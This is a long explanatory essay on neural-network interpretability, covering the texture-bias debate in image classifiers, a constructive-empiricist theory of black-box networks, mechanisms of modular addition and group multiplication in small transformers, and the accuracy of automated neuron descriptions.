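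The measured shape bias also depends on which answers are permitted. When Kim and colleagues let CNNs choose from all their labels, the networks named the shape correctly for about 4% of the hybrid pictures and the texture for 21%. When the choice was restricted to a few categories, they named the shape for 20% and the texture for 30%. Those averages would give a shape bias of 16% with all the labels and 40% with the restricted set. People also struggled with the pictures and often disagreed about which textures they were seeing.

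Kim and colleagues made 6,000 new pictures that show a shape or a texture alone, and scored networks by how high they ranked the correct label. ResNet-50's texture share was 0.49, almost even, compared with 0.77 on the hybrids. However, they chose categories that are easy to recognise by one cue, such as clocks by shape and strawberries by texture. The result therefore shows that the network can use either cue when that cue is highly informative, but not which cue it uses to recognise a cat. They also checked the new test partly by whether it gave the results they expected for various training methods, so it would be weak evidence against those expectations.

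"Shape" is also ambiguous. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) generated pairs of pictures in which both pictures use the same 16 square patches. For example, the patches form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Because the patches are identical, local texture can't distinguish the two pictures. A network scores only if it labels both correctly, and with nine categories this would happen by chance for about one pair in 81.

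Scores varied widely across the 86 models. Two vision transformers of the same size had similar accuracy on ImageNet (76% and 75%) but scored 24% and 78%. The one that scored 78% had learned from pictures paired with text. Training on repainted pictures, which had greatly increased the shape bias, made little or no difference to this score. A network can apparently learn to ignore texture and attend to contours without learning how the parts of an animal fit together.

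When a standard ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 is shown the hybrid pictures of 2018 and is limited to 16 categories, it picks the texture's category in about 78% of the cases where it picks either the texture's or the shape's. That result has held up, but researchers dispute whether it shows that the network "relies on texture", because what a network picks when cues conflict, how much worse it performs when a cue is removed and how well it performs with one cue alone are different quantities. Experiments on inputs and outputs have succeeded in separating these quantities, but they haven't yet produced a short rule about texture that holds for all three.

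### A theory that must fit every observation

The evidence about texture is spread over papers that use different pictures, networks and scores. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) proposes that researchers instead maintain a single theory of a single network and revise it for as long as the network is in use. Its idea of a theory comes from constructive empiricism, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen set out in *The Scientific Image* (1980).

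Scientific realists hold that science aims at theories that are true, including in what they say about things nobody can observe, such as electrons. Van Fraassen holds that science aims only at empirically adequate theories, whose claims about observable things are true. On his view, a physicist can accept a theory of electrons and explain things with it while remaining agnostic about whether electrons exist. Accepting a theory involves believing that it is empirically adequate and committing to work with it as new phenomena turn up. Simplicity and convenience are "pragmatic virtues", which are reasons to use a theory but not to believe it.

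Müller and colleagues derive three obligations from this. Empirical adequacy requires the theory to agree with the network on every recorded observation. This is stricter than the usual standard for surrogate models, which are simple models that imitate a complicated one and may make some errors. Adaptability requires a procedure, set in advance, for restoring agreement whenever a new observation breaks it. Auditability requires enough documentation for an outsider to check the assumptions, choices and revisions. The theory is not meant to describe how the network actually reaches its answers.

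A lookup table would be empirically adequate too, so maintainers also have to limit which theories they allow and prefer compact ones.

### The Constructive Box Theorizer

Müller and colleagues demonstrate the idea on a small network that sorts abalone, a kind of sea snail, into three classes from seven measurements, such as size and weight. The network is right only 64% of the time, but this doesn't matter here because the theory is about the network, not abalone. Their algorithm, the Constructive Box Theorizer, builds a theory from rules called boxes, such as "if the length is between these two values and the weight is between those two, the network outputs class 2".

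For each new animal, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It runs the network and records the measurements and the label. A method called LIME then runs the network on 5,000 altered copies of the input and estimates how much each measurement contributed to the label. The algorithm keeps the three highest-scoring measurements, or fewer if fewer have positive scores, and adds everything to the store of observations.
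2. It looks up the boxes that use exactly this set of measurements. If there are none, it makes a new box that contains only this animal.
3. If such boxes exist but the animal falls outside all of them, it makes a one-animal box and tries to merge it with others of the same label. It undoes any merger that would overlap another box.
4. If the animal falls inside a box with the right label, nothing changes.
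5. If the box has the wrong label, the observation contradicts the theory. The algorithm dissolves the box, gives each stored animal in it a box of its own, and merges these again under the same restriction.

Two animals may have the same important measurements, with identical values, but different labels. No boxes can tell the two apart, so the algorithm raises the limit from three measurements to four and rebuilds the whole theory from the store. If it still fails with all the important measurements, people have to change what they record.

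Of the demonstration's 4,177 observations, 187 (4.5%) led to a revision. The final theory had 20 boxes spread over 16 sets of measurements and agreed with the network on every observation. The limit never rose above three. Twenty rules for 4,177 answers is impressive compression, and since each observation was new to the theory when it arrived, the 95.5% that required no change look like successful predictions.

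These results are weaker than they look, because the algorithm first runs the network to get its label, and LIME then picks out the measurements that support that label. With 20 boxes in 16 sets, at least 12 of the sets must contain just one box, and therefore just one label. For those sets, the choice of measurements already determines the label for every recorded animal, and nobody can make that choice without running the network. The theory summarises what the network did and can show which ranges went with which label, but it can't replace the network as a predictor. Other theories might fit the same labels with different rules. Müller and colleagues include LIME's scores among the observations partly to narrow the range of theories that fit, but they accept that this doesn't reveal the network's real reasoning.

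### Experiments on language models

An experimenter can vary a language model's input in ordinary words. In *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) recommend borrowing the methods of experimental psychology. They argue that behaviour is what users encounter, and that many interesting behaviours appear only in very large models, whose internals are the hardest to analyse. Outsiders can also run such experiments on commercial models whose weights are secret. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* adds that researchers discovered in-context learning, and the benefit of asking a model to think step by step, by trying prompts rather than studying weights. An experimenter can also return to exactly the same model and change one detail, which is impossible with a person who remembers the first attempt.

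Hagendorff and colleagues recommend experiments of the form "if the model has ability X, we should see Y, and otherwise Z", with controls to exclude other reasons for Y. They don't recommend simply asking a model about itself, because its answers to personality questionnaires, for instance, change a great deal with the wording of the prompt. A model that fails a test may still have the ability, just as people who can do arithmetic sometimes make mistakes.

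*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* recounts an experiment by McCoy and colleagues that tested how general GPT-4's abilities were, after earlier explorers had reported many striking ones. The experiment used a shift cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. With a shift of three, CAT becomes FDW. The experimenters asked the model either to decode text into English or to encode English with the same cipher. These are almost the same task, since encoding with a shift of three is identical to decoding with a shift of 23. A model with a general rule for shifting letters should therefore do about equally well at both, but GPT-4 could decode and had trouble encoding.

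So "GPT-4 can use shift ciphers" was too broad, and the evidence supported only a rule about decoding. The experiment doesn't show why GPT-4 was better at decoding than encoding. One possible reason is that decoded text is ordinary English, which a model trained to predict text can partly guess, while encoded text looks like gibberish. This would fit the finding that GPT-4 counted better when the answer was a common number. It also implies that decoding should get worse when the hidden sentence is unlikely, which can also be tested with prompts.

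Behavioural tests can also become less informative if their questions enter a model's training text. Hagendorff and colleagues report that GPT-3 showed some of the reasoning biases psychologists have found in people, and that these had largely disappeared in later models. The later models may reason better, or they may have been trained on the psychologists' questions. The old questions can't distinguish between these explanations, but new questions with the same structure might.

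### Inputs of a new kind

One objection is that a rule fitted to past observations may not hold for new kinds of input. The philosopher Gideon Rosen raised a similar difficulty for van Fraassen. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* explains, empirical adequacy covers all actual observable phenomena, including those that nobody has observed or ever will. Rosen pointed out that the evidence at any moment fits the claim that a theory is adequate to everything observable no better than it fits the weaker claim that the theory is adequate to everything observed so far. Müller and colleagues make only the weaker claim and don't guarantee anything about behaviour that isn't in the store.

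Their earlier paper, Müller, Toborek and colleagues, in *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, had asked for more. There a theory also had to predict well on inputs that the algorithm had not used. On 626 such abalone, the boxes matched the network's label for between 83% and 98%, depending on the method for scoring measurements and the limit on their number. For a network that classified dry beans, the range was 74% to 97%. With LIME on a breast-cancer dataset the figure fell below 50%, because for 56% of the cases that the algorithm learned from, LIME found no measurement that supported the network's label. (These figures share the weakness described above, since the method consults the network before the boxes apply.)

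The boxes never extend beyond values already observed, which is useful because anyone using the theory can see when it makes no prediction. In one of the abalone theories, 87% of the new animals fell in a box with the right label, 2% in a box with the wrong label and 11% in no box, so most of the failures were visible. A rule such as "CNNs rely on texture" has no such limits unless somebody adds them.

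Sampling lets us put an upper limit on how often a rule fails for inputs of a familiar kind. Suppose a rule has exceptions at a rate p, and we test it on n new inputs drawn at random from the same source. The chance of meeting no exception is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p = 3/n. If 3,000 random photographs produce no exception, we can be fairly confident that the rate among such photographs is below one in a thousand. But however many photographs we test, the result doesn't limit the rate for images of a different kind, such as cats with elephant skin.

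The texture episode suggests a partial remedy. An ordinary photograph of a cat shows both its shape and its fur, so a rule about shape and a rule about texture could predict the network's answers equally well. More photographs of this kind would not have separated the rules, so researchers built pictures on which the two disagreed. They can do the same for any pair of rules they have thought of, and each time the surviving rule covers a wider range of inputs. They can't test for a rival rule that nobody has proposed, and a network tested on a million inputs may still behave differently on a kind nobody has tried. Studying the network's internals might suggest which kinds to try.

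## Does what a network does settle how it does it?

Merge sort and insertion sort return the same list by different steps, so for programs that people write, what a program does does not settle how it does it. Trained networks could be different, because training might push every network with the same task towards the same steps. Researchers have examined this with networks that add numbers modulo p, which means adding as usual, dividing by p and keeping the remainder. For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2. An experimenter can run such a network on all p² pairs of numbers and record every answer, so only the mechanism is unknown.

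### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. They used a network with four attention heads followed by one layer of 512 units, and trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network grokked, and began to answer the other pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

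They found that the network adds by turning around a circle. Imagine the numbers from 0 to p − 1 spaced evenly around a clock face. The size of one step is the angle w = 2πk/p, where k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 1, the numbers go around the circle once. The algorithm has three steps:

1. The first weights turn a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on the circle, and do the same for b.
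2. The attention heads and units combine the two points by the usual trigonometric identities:
cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. For every possible answer c, the last weights compute
cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)
and add up the results for several values of k. The total is the score for c.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns, which happens here only when c is the right remainder. The network does not need to divide to find the remainder, because a full turn leads back to the same point.

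When p = 7 and k = 1, each step is about 51.4 degrees, so a = 5 lies at 257.1 degrees and b = 4 at 205.7. The angles add up to 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the position of 2.

| Score for c = | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
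| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Both frequencies peak at c = 2, but their next-best answers differ, so adding them makes the right answer stand out more. This matters for large p because, with p = 113 and a single frequency, the best wrong answers would score 0.998 against 1 for the right one. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Nanda and colleagues found the frequencies with a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves. The first weights consisted almost entirely of waves at six frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of these. The weights leading from the units to the scores could be approximated using ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, with an error of under 0.55%. Along these directions, cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) accounted for 93 to 98% of the variation in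 the units' activations. Of the 512 units, 433 each closely followed a single frequency.

These waves might have been present without affecting the output, so Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network. They replaced the activations of the 433 units with fitted formulas, which raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. When they removed the ten directions from the activations, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability.

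This is strong evidence that the network uses these waves. But the fitted formulas contain products of cosines, and a unit can only add its inputs and replace negative totals with zero. The fit shows that the products are there but not how the units compute them, and much of the later disagreement is about that.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the algorithm described above the "clock". They trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which can multiply because it weights one token's values by proportions that depend on the other tokens. In the other, they fixed all the attention proportions at the same value, so that attention could only add. Both learned to answer perfectly.

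The network with fixed attention seemed to use another algorithm, which they named the pizza. It averages the two points on the circle, which gives a point inside the circle:

½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

All pairs with the same remainder have their midpoints on one line through the centre, and each answer has its own line, so the circle divides into slices. The angle of the midpoint is half the angle the network needs. The units can double it using absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two units that cut off negative totals can together produce an absolute value. The score for c is then about

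|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)).

The first factor depends on how far apart a and b are, and the second is the clock algorithm's score. With p = 7 and k = 1, the right answer to 5 + 4 scores 0.90. The sum 3 + 6 also gives 2, but the right answer scores only 0.22, because 3 and 6 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is close to the centre. In the clock algorithm, the right answer scores 1 for both sums.

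Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the networks apart. They calculated a "distance irrelevance" from the scores of correct answers by dividing the average spread among pairs with the same a − b by the spread over all pairs. A value near 0 means a − b almost determines the score, as in the pizza algorithm. They also measured how the score responds to a small change in the point for a and in the point for b. In the pizza algorithm only the sum of the two points matters, so the two responses should be the same.

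| | Fixed attention (pizza) | Ordinary attention (clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Similarity of the two responses | 99% | 33% |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91% | 100% |

With only one circle kept, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, and the clock formula for 75%.

Distance irrelevance uses only the network's outputs. The two networks give the same answers but different scores, so the scores are enough to tell them apart without examining any activations. Their input-output functions are the same only if "output" means the chosen answer. Even identical scores would not show that two networks use the same mechanism, because a lookup table of 59 × 59 × 59 numbers could reproduce either network's scores.

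The clock and pizza algorithms also don't describe every network. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers in the experiments arranged the numbers in circles, and fewer than 12% of the deeper ones did. Zhong and colleagues left the remaining mechanisms largely unexplained.

### One algorithm or several?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded two of Zhong and colleagues' trained networks, a clock and a pizza, and examined the totals that the units compute before they cut off negative values. Each total was close to a wave in a plus a wave in b:

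cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′).

If the shifts φ and φ′ are equal, the total depends only on the sum of the two points on the circle, and the pizza algorithm starts from that sum. Two dimensions are then enough to describe all the totals for one frequency, and in both networks two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation. The network thought to use the clock algorithm contained the pizza's disc of midpoints. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the two networks use the same algorithm, and that the clock, though possible in theory, "does not occur naturally in practice".

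This is a serious problem for the claim that attention completes the rotation before the units do anything, but less of one for most of Nanda and colleagues' evidence, which concerned activations after the units had set negative totals to zero. Still, the two networks that Zhong and colleagues measured scored 0.17 and 0.85 for distance irrelevance, so they must differ somewhere. Whether they are two algorithms or two versions of one depends on how much detail an algorithm is supposed to include.

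McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, deliberately include less detail. They compare the clock and the pizza to two programs that search a network of links in the same order but store their lists differently. They propose an abstract algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one find a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 satisfies both.

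A prime such as 59 or 113 has no smaller factors to divide by, so the networks can only approximate this. A unit with a given frequency is active for a set of numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle, and this gives a rough clue about the answer. Units with other frequencies give other clues, and the right answer is the one that fits them all. McCracken and colleagues prove that m frequencies chosen at random will, with probability at least ρ, separate the right answer from every wrong one by more than a fraction δ of the maximum score, provided that

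m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, four frequencies give at least an even chance of a margin above a tenth of the maximum. The network of Nanda and colleagues had five.

At a high enough level of abstraction, all networks that add correctly use the same algorithm: "produce the right remainder". So a proposal like this one is only as interesting as what it rules out. It rules out a fair amount, since a network that had memorised the table of sums would not be expected to contain these waves. McCracken and colleagues also predicted that the number of frequencies would grow only with the logarithm of n, and found this in three kinds of network. But the template leaves out whatever separates 0.17 from 0.85. McCracken and colleagues also don't know why some simple networks, which cannot learn their own lists of activations for the input numbers,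 use nearly every possible frequency instead of a handful.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one of those simple networks in more detail. It added modulo 23 and used all 11 frequencies. Each unit was noisy on its own, but the units that shared a frequency had shifts spread evenly around the circle, so their errors largely cancelled when the last layer added their outputs, as in a majority vote. Which frequency a unit had after training depended on its random starting weights, so a network's task and design together don't determine what each unit does. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) adds that training doesn't have to find waves just because they can represent modular addition.

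### Reordering five objects

A second dispute began when researchers moved from addition modulo p to tasks based on other groups. A group is a set of operations in which doing one and then another always has the same effect as a single operation from the set. The reorderings of five objects, for example, form a group with 120 members. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small attention-free networks to combine two reorderings, a and b, into the single reordering ab.

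Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks use a general version of the rotation algorithm. A matrix, which is a square table of numbers, can represent a reordering, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined reordering. In their account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes c, and adds up the diagonal to get the score for c. In the simplest version, the matrices have five rows and columns of zeros and ones, and the diagonal sum counts the objects that end up where they started. If c is correct, undoing it puts all five back. For addition modulo p, the matrices are rotations, and the diagonal sum is 2cos(w(a+b−c)).

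In the network they studied most closely, two scoring patterns of this kind accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores, and removing the rest didn't increase the loss. The lists of activations for a and b also used only the 17 dimensions that the matrices for those two patterns require.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with the same design and came to a different conclusion. They noticed that the total reaching a unit took only a few distinct values, which depended on simple facts such as where a reordering sends object 1. In a typical unit, a number from a and a number from b cancel exactly when ab sends object 1 to place 5. There are 25 facts of the form "object i goes to place j", and together they identify any reordering. The network could therefore find ab by elimination, without multiplying any matrices.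 (Mathematicians call the sets of reorderings that share such a fact cosets.)

It is hard to tell from the scores which account is right, because in the simplest case both accounts give the same score. The number of facts that ab and c have in common equals the number of objects that return to their places when c is undone, which is also the sum of the diagonal of the matrix product. Stander and colleagues used a similar argument to show that much of the evidence for the matrix account fitted theirs equally well. They also searched for matrix multiplication inside the networks and found none, except for the one-number matrices that record whether a reordering is odd or even.

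They then intervened in 128 networks. If the units work by cancellation, reversing the signs of the contributions from both a and b should do no harm, while reversing only one should ruin accuracy. Accuracy stayed at 100% in the first case and fell to 0% in the second. But an ideal matrix multiplier would behave the same way, since two minus signs cancel and a single one negates every score. In a more telling test, Stander and colleagues replaced each unit's fixed rule with an absolute value. The loss fell, as expected under cancellation, and they say the matrix account doesn't predict this.

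In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) later ran the same interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and the results were in the same direction as before. They concluded that such interventions can provide strong evidence against an explanation but only weak evidence for it.

According to Wu and colleagues, both sides had described something real but missed how the parts fit together. The matrices move a small set of arrows onto one another, for example five evenly spaced arrows in four dimensions, and each unit handles one ordered pair of arrows. Any unit built this way shows both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern. The account also solves the old puzzle of why the networks had learned one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another of the same size. The more common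 kind needs at least five arrows, and so 25 units, while the other needs ten arrows and 100 units.

Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy for each of 100 networks, a method known as compact proofs. They could guarantee at least 95% for 45 of the networks, whereas the coset account gave no guarantee for any of them. Their own account also gave no guarantee for roughly half of the networks, and when they looked inside these, they found that many didn't fit it. In some, for instance, certain pairs of arrows were missing. Yet the average accuracy of the 100 networks on all inputs was 100% after rounding. The networks had the same design and task and gave almost exactly the same answers, but they differed inside. This is the most direct evidence that a network's behaviour doesn't settle how it works. The evidence doesn't depend on the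 choice between matrices and cosets, because every network that Wu and colleagues examined showed both patterns.

### Is there a correct explanation inside the network?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two ways an explanation can match a network. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match, meaning that the activations it predicts at each layer are close to the real ones over a stated range of inputs. A one-line program that divides by 113 and keeps the remainder is perfectly behaviourally faithful to a network that adds modulo 113, but not at all explanatorily faithful. Causal abstraction is a formal theory of when a simpler account matches a network's internal steps.

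They also claim that the network contains something for an explanation to match. A network that succeeds on new data has picked up regularities, and has formed internal structure in the process. They call the idealised explanation of the network's behaviour in terms of this structure the "ur-explanation", after the German prefix for "original". They hold that it is unique and is present in the network whether or not anybody finds it, so researchers extract it rather than invent it. They allow that it may be uninteresting, since a network may have memorised its answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb.

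The work on modular addition supports part of this. People can know all of a network's answers and still be wrong about how it adds, and measurements can show that they are wrong. The idea of a single correct explanation is harder to defend. A complete record of the network's arithmetic is useless as an explanation, but it matches every activation exactly, so explanatory faithfulness alone can't distinguish it from the ur-explanation. The ur-explanation also has to be shorter, so someone must decide which details to leave out. The clock and pizza networks run the same algorithm if enough detail is omitted, but not if more is included. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision". This is compatible with a single ur-explanation if the coarser accounts all approximate it. But then whether two networks use the same algorithm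 can't be settled until someone chooses the precision.

A more sceptical view is that mechanism matters only where it changes predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a related position, which treats networks as black boxes that infer patterns from data. On this view, calling two circuits equivalent can only be a claim about their behaviour. A sceptic could point out that both of Zhong and colleagues' networks get all 3,481 sums right. For anyone who only wants sums, the difference between the networks has no consequences, and whether they run one algorithm or two looks like a question of terminology.

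But the mechanism does change some predictions, even here. The pizza formula predicts which sums a damaged network will get wrong. With only one circle left, the fixed-attention network was right 33% of the time, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. Knowing the mechanism can also reveal what is happening during training. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would do using only its five final frequencies, and this measure began to improve thousands of passes before the answers to new sums did. They could compute it only because they already knew the finished network's frequencies, and they could not predict when the sudden improvement on new sums would come. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Networks trained with many wrong labels answered only 0.40% of sums correctly, but the shifts of their waves were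 still largely related in the right way. Idealised networks built from those shifts answered 95.8% correctly.

The sceptic can accept all of these predictions, since they are about damage, training and rebuilding. The remaining dispute is fairly narrow. Researchers can inspect activations, unlike electrons, so any difference in mechanism is also a difference in something they can measure. The sceptic needs to say which measurements count, and that depends on what someone wants to do with the network.

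Modular addition is also the case that best supports the sceptic, because researchers can check every input. When they can't check every input, two mechanisms that agree on everything tested may disagree elsewhere. Early in training, Nanda and colleagues' network answered its roughly 3,800 training sums from memory, and after grokking it answered the same sums by rotation. Researchers who looked only at its answers to those sums would have missed the change, but on the other 8,900 or so, the early network was mostly wrong and the later one was almost always right.

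## How accurate are written descriptions of neurons and features?

In the networks that add, hundreds of units followed the same few waves, so researchers could describe them all at once. Different units in a language model respond to different subjects, and nobody has time to study hundreds of thousands of them by hand. Since 2023, researchers have had other language models write the descriptions. A typical one might read "this neuron fires on references to Canada". This is a descriptive generalisation about part of a network, and anyone can test it by checking whether the neuron activates on texts that mention Canada and stays inactive on others.

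### One model describes, another predicts

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out the procedure, which goes roughly like this for each neuron:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and pick out the 20 that excite the neuron most.
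2. Show GPT-4 these texts with the neuron's activation on each token, and ask for a short description of what excites the neuron.
3. Give the description to a second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, along with some text but no activations. The simulator predicts the activation on each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predictions s and the real activations a:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

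Here ā and s̄ are averages. The score is 1 if predictions and activations rise and fall exactly in step, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a small random sample may contain no activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore often used "top-and-random" scoring, which mixes texts that strongly activate the neuron with texts drawn at random.

Of the descriptions of 307,200 neurons, about 1,700, or 0.6%, scored at least 0.8. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a short summary of the paper with the same title, says that the vast majority scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting". In one layer, the average score was 0.147. Bills and colleagues raised it to 0.718 by describing directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, instead of single neurons, but they had adjusted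 those directions to get a high score.

Later researchers mostly moved from neurons to features found by sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of directions, using only a few at a time. Its training doesn't test whether these directions mean anything to people, so they still have to be described. EleutherAI, an open research group, put the cost of describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 at $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a model to write a description from the feature's direction alone, without examples. The model learns by imitating existing descriptions, so it probably learns their mistakes too.

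It is harder to say how much accuracy has improved since 2023, because researchers now describe different objects and score the descriptions differently. They changed the scoring partly because the original score had a serious fault.

### Too broad and too narrow

Suppose a neuron responds to references to Canada and has the activations below on six sentences. The describing model receives only the top two sentences, and might produce any of the three descriptions on the right. "Yes" means that the description predicts activity on that sentence.

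| Sentence | Activation | "Places" | "Winter in Canada" | "Canada" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow closed the airport in Toronto. | 9 | yes | yes | yes |
| Canada had its coldest winter in years. | 8 | yes | yes | yes |
| Canada's parliament met on Tuesday. | 7 | yes | no | yes |
| Voters in Kenya chose a president. | 0 | yes | no | no |
| The train to Paris was late. | 0 | yes | no | no |
| She forgot to buy milk. | 0 | no | no | no |
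| **Correlation over all six** | | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.99 |

All three descriptions fit the top two sentences, but "places" wrongly predicts activity for the sentences about Kenya and Paris, and "winter in Canada" fails to predict it for the one about the parliament. Two standard measures separate these errors. Precision is the share of predicted activity that actually occurs, and recall is the share of actual activity that the description predicts. "Places" has a precision of 60% and a recall of 100%, while "winter in Canada" has 100% and 67%.

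Now suppose the test uses only the top two sentences and one random sentence, the one about milk. The three descriptions make identical predictions, and each scores above 0.99. Top-and-random scoring has this weakness whenever random texts are unlikely to include cases the description gets wrong.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, in which a neuron responds only to "2000" but is described as responding to "2000" and "2001". Half of what the description covers is wrong. But if one text in a thousand contains "2001", testing the description on five random texts will reveal the error only about 0.5% of the time.

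In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 such scores. They paired each neuron with a correct or best-fitting concept, then corrupted the concept's labels. In one test they deleted half of the positive labels at random, as if the description were too narrow. In the other they doubled the number of positive labels by adding false ones, as if it were too broad. A sound score should drop in both tests. The table gives the percentage of real neurons for which each score dropped.

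| Score | Labels deleted | Labels added |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, random inputs | 99% | 100% |
| Correlation, top-and-random inputs | 88% | 60% |
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Difference in average activation | 60% | 99% |

Only five of the 18 scores passed, one of which was plain correlation. Researchers often test a description by showing people a neuron's top examples and asking whether the description fits. This measures recall, so it can't detect a description that is too broad. The problem is worst for neurons that are rarely active, and sparse autoencoders are designed to produce rarely active features.

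People can judge a wider sample of inputs instead, but this is expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) describes a plan to use three paid raters and 180 inputs per neuron. Checking each description would cost about $2.20, and the resulting correlation would have an expected error of 20 to 25%. At that price, checking one description for every neuron in GPT-2 XL would cost about $676,000.

### What the best descriptions of 2023 got wrong

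Huang and colleagues checked 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. To find false alarms, they had GPT-3.5 list words that each description covered and put them into sentences. To find misses, they searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron, and asked GPT-3.5 whether the description covered them. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron, supposedly responding to four-digit years, was active on 1959 but not on 2003. Another, supposedly responding to days of the week, was active on Wednesday but not on Thursday.

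Among these 300 descriptions, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with the new one, which combined precision and recall. The original scores were all between 0.8 and 1, and a range that narrow would weaken any correlation. The new test also counted every activation above zero, even faint ones, which can lower the score of a description of what excites a neuron strongly. Even so, these were the best of 307,200 descriptions, and a third of the activity they predicted didn't occur.

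Some descriptions were also too vague to test cleanly. More than 30% of all the descriptions contained the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or only pizza toppings, and whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" covers question marks. They suggest that a programming language might be better than English for writing descriptions.

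A description can be right about when a neuron is active even if the network does not use that activity. Huang and colleagues tested whether the network uses it by changing the neuron's activation. Suppose a neuron is described as representing years, and the model correctly continues "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The experimenter runs this prompt again, but sets the neuron to the activation it had on "The year after 2000 is". If the model's answer depends on the year this neuron represents, the model should now output 2001.

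Huang and colleagues tested descriptions of neurons on tasks such as converting miles to kilometres, changing the tense of verbs and naming capitals. They chose groups of neurons by their descriptions and swapped their activations. This changed the answer about as often as swapping groups chosen at random, except for numbers. Groups chosen by measuring which neurons were active on the relevant words changed the answer far more often, so the layers contained neurons that mattered, but the descriptions mostly failed to identify them. They never found a single neuron that could change an answer by itself.

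OpenAI had said that its method described neurons only in terms of the input and did not cover their effects. The intervention results therefore don't contradict the descriptions, but they are evidence against using the descriptions to choose which neurons to edit.

### One neuron, several datasets

The choice of text matters at every step. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), two years before GPT-4 wrote its descriptions. They studied BERT, a language model from Google that turns a sentence into a list of 768 activations, and looked up the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in its last layer. Among questions from the website Quora, these sentences asked about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they began with a date and described a historical event. In novels, they described people taking things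 out of pockets and briefcases.

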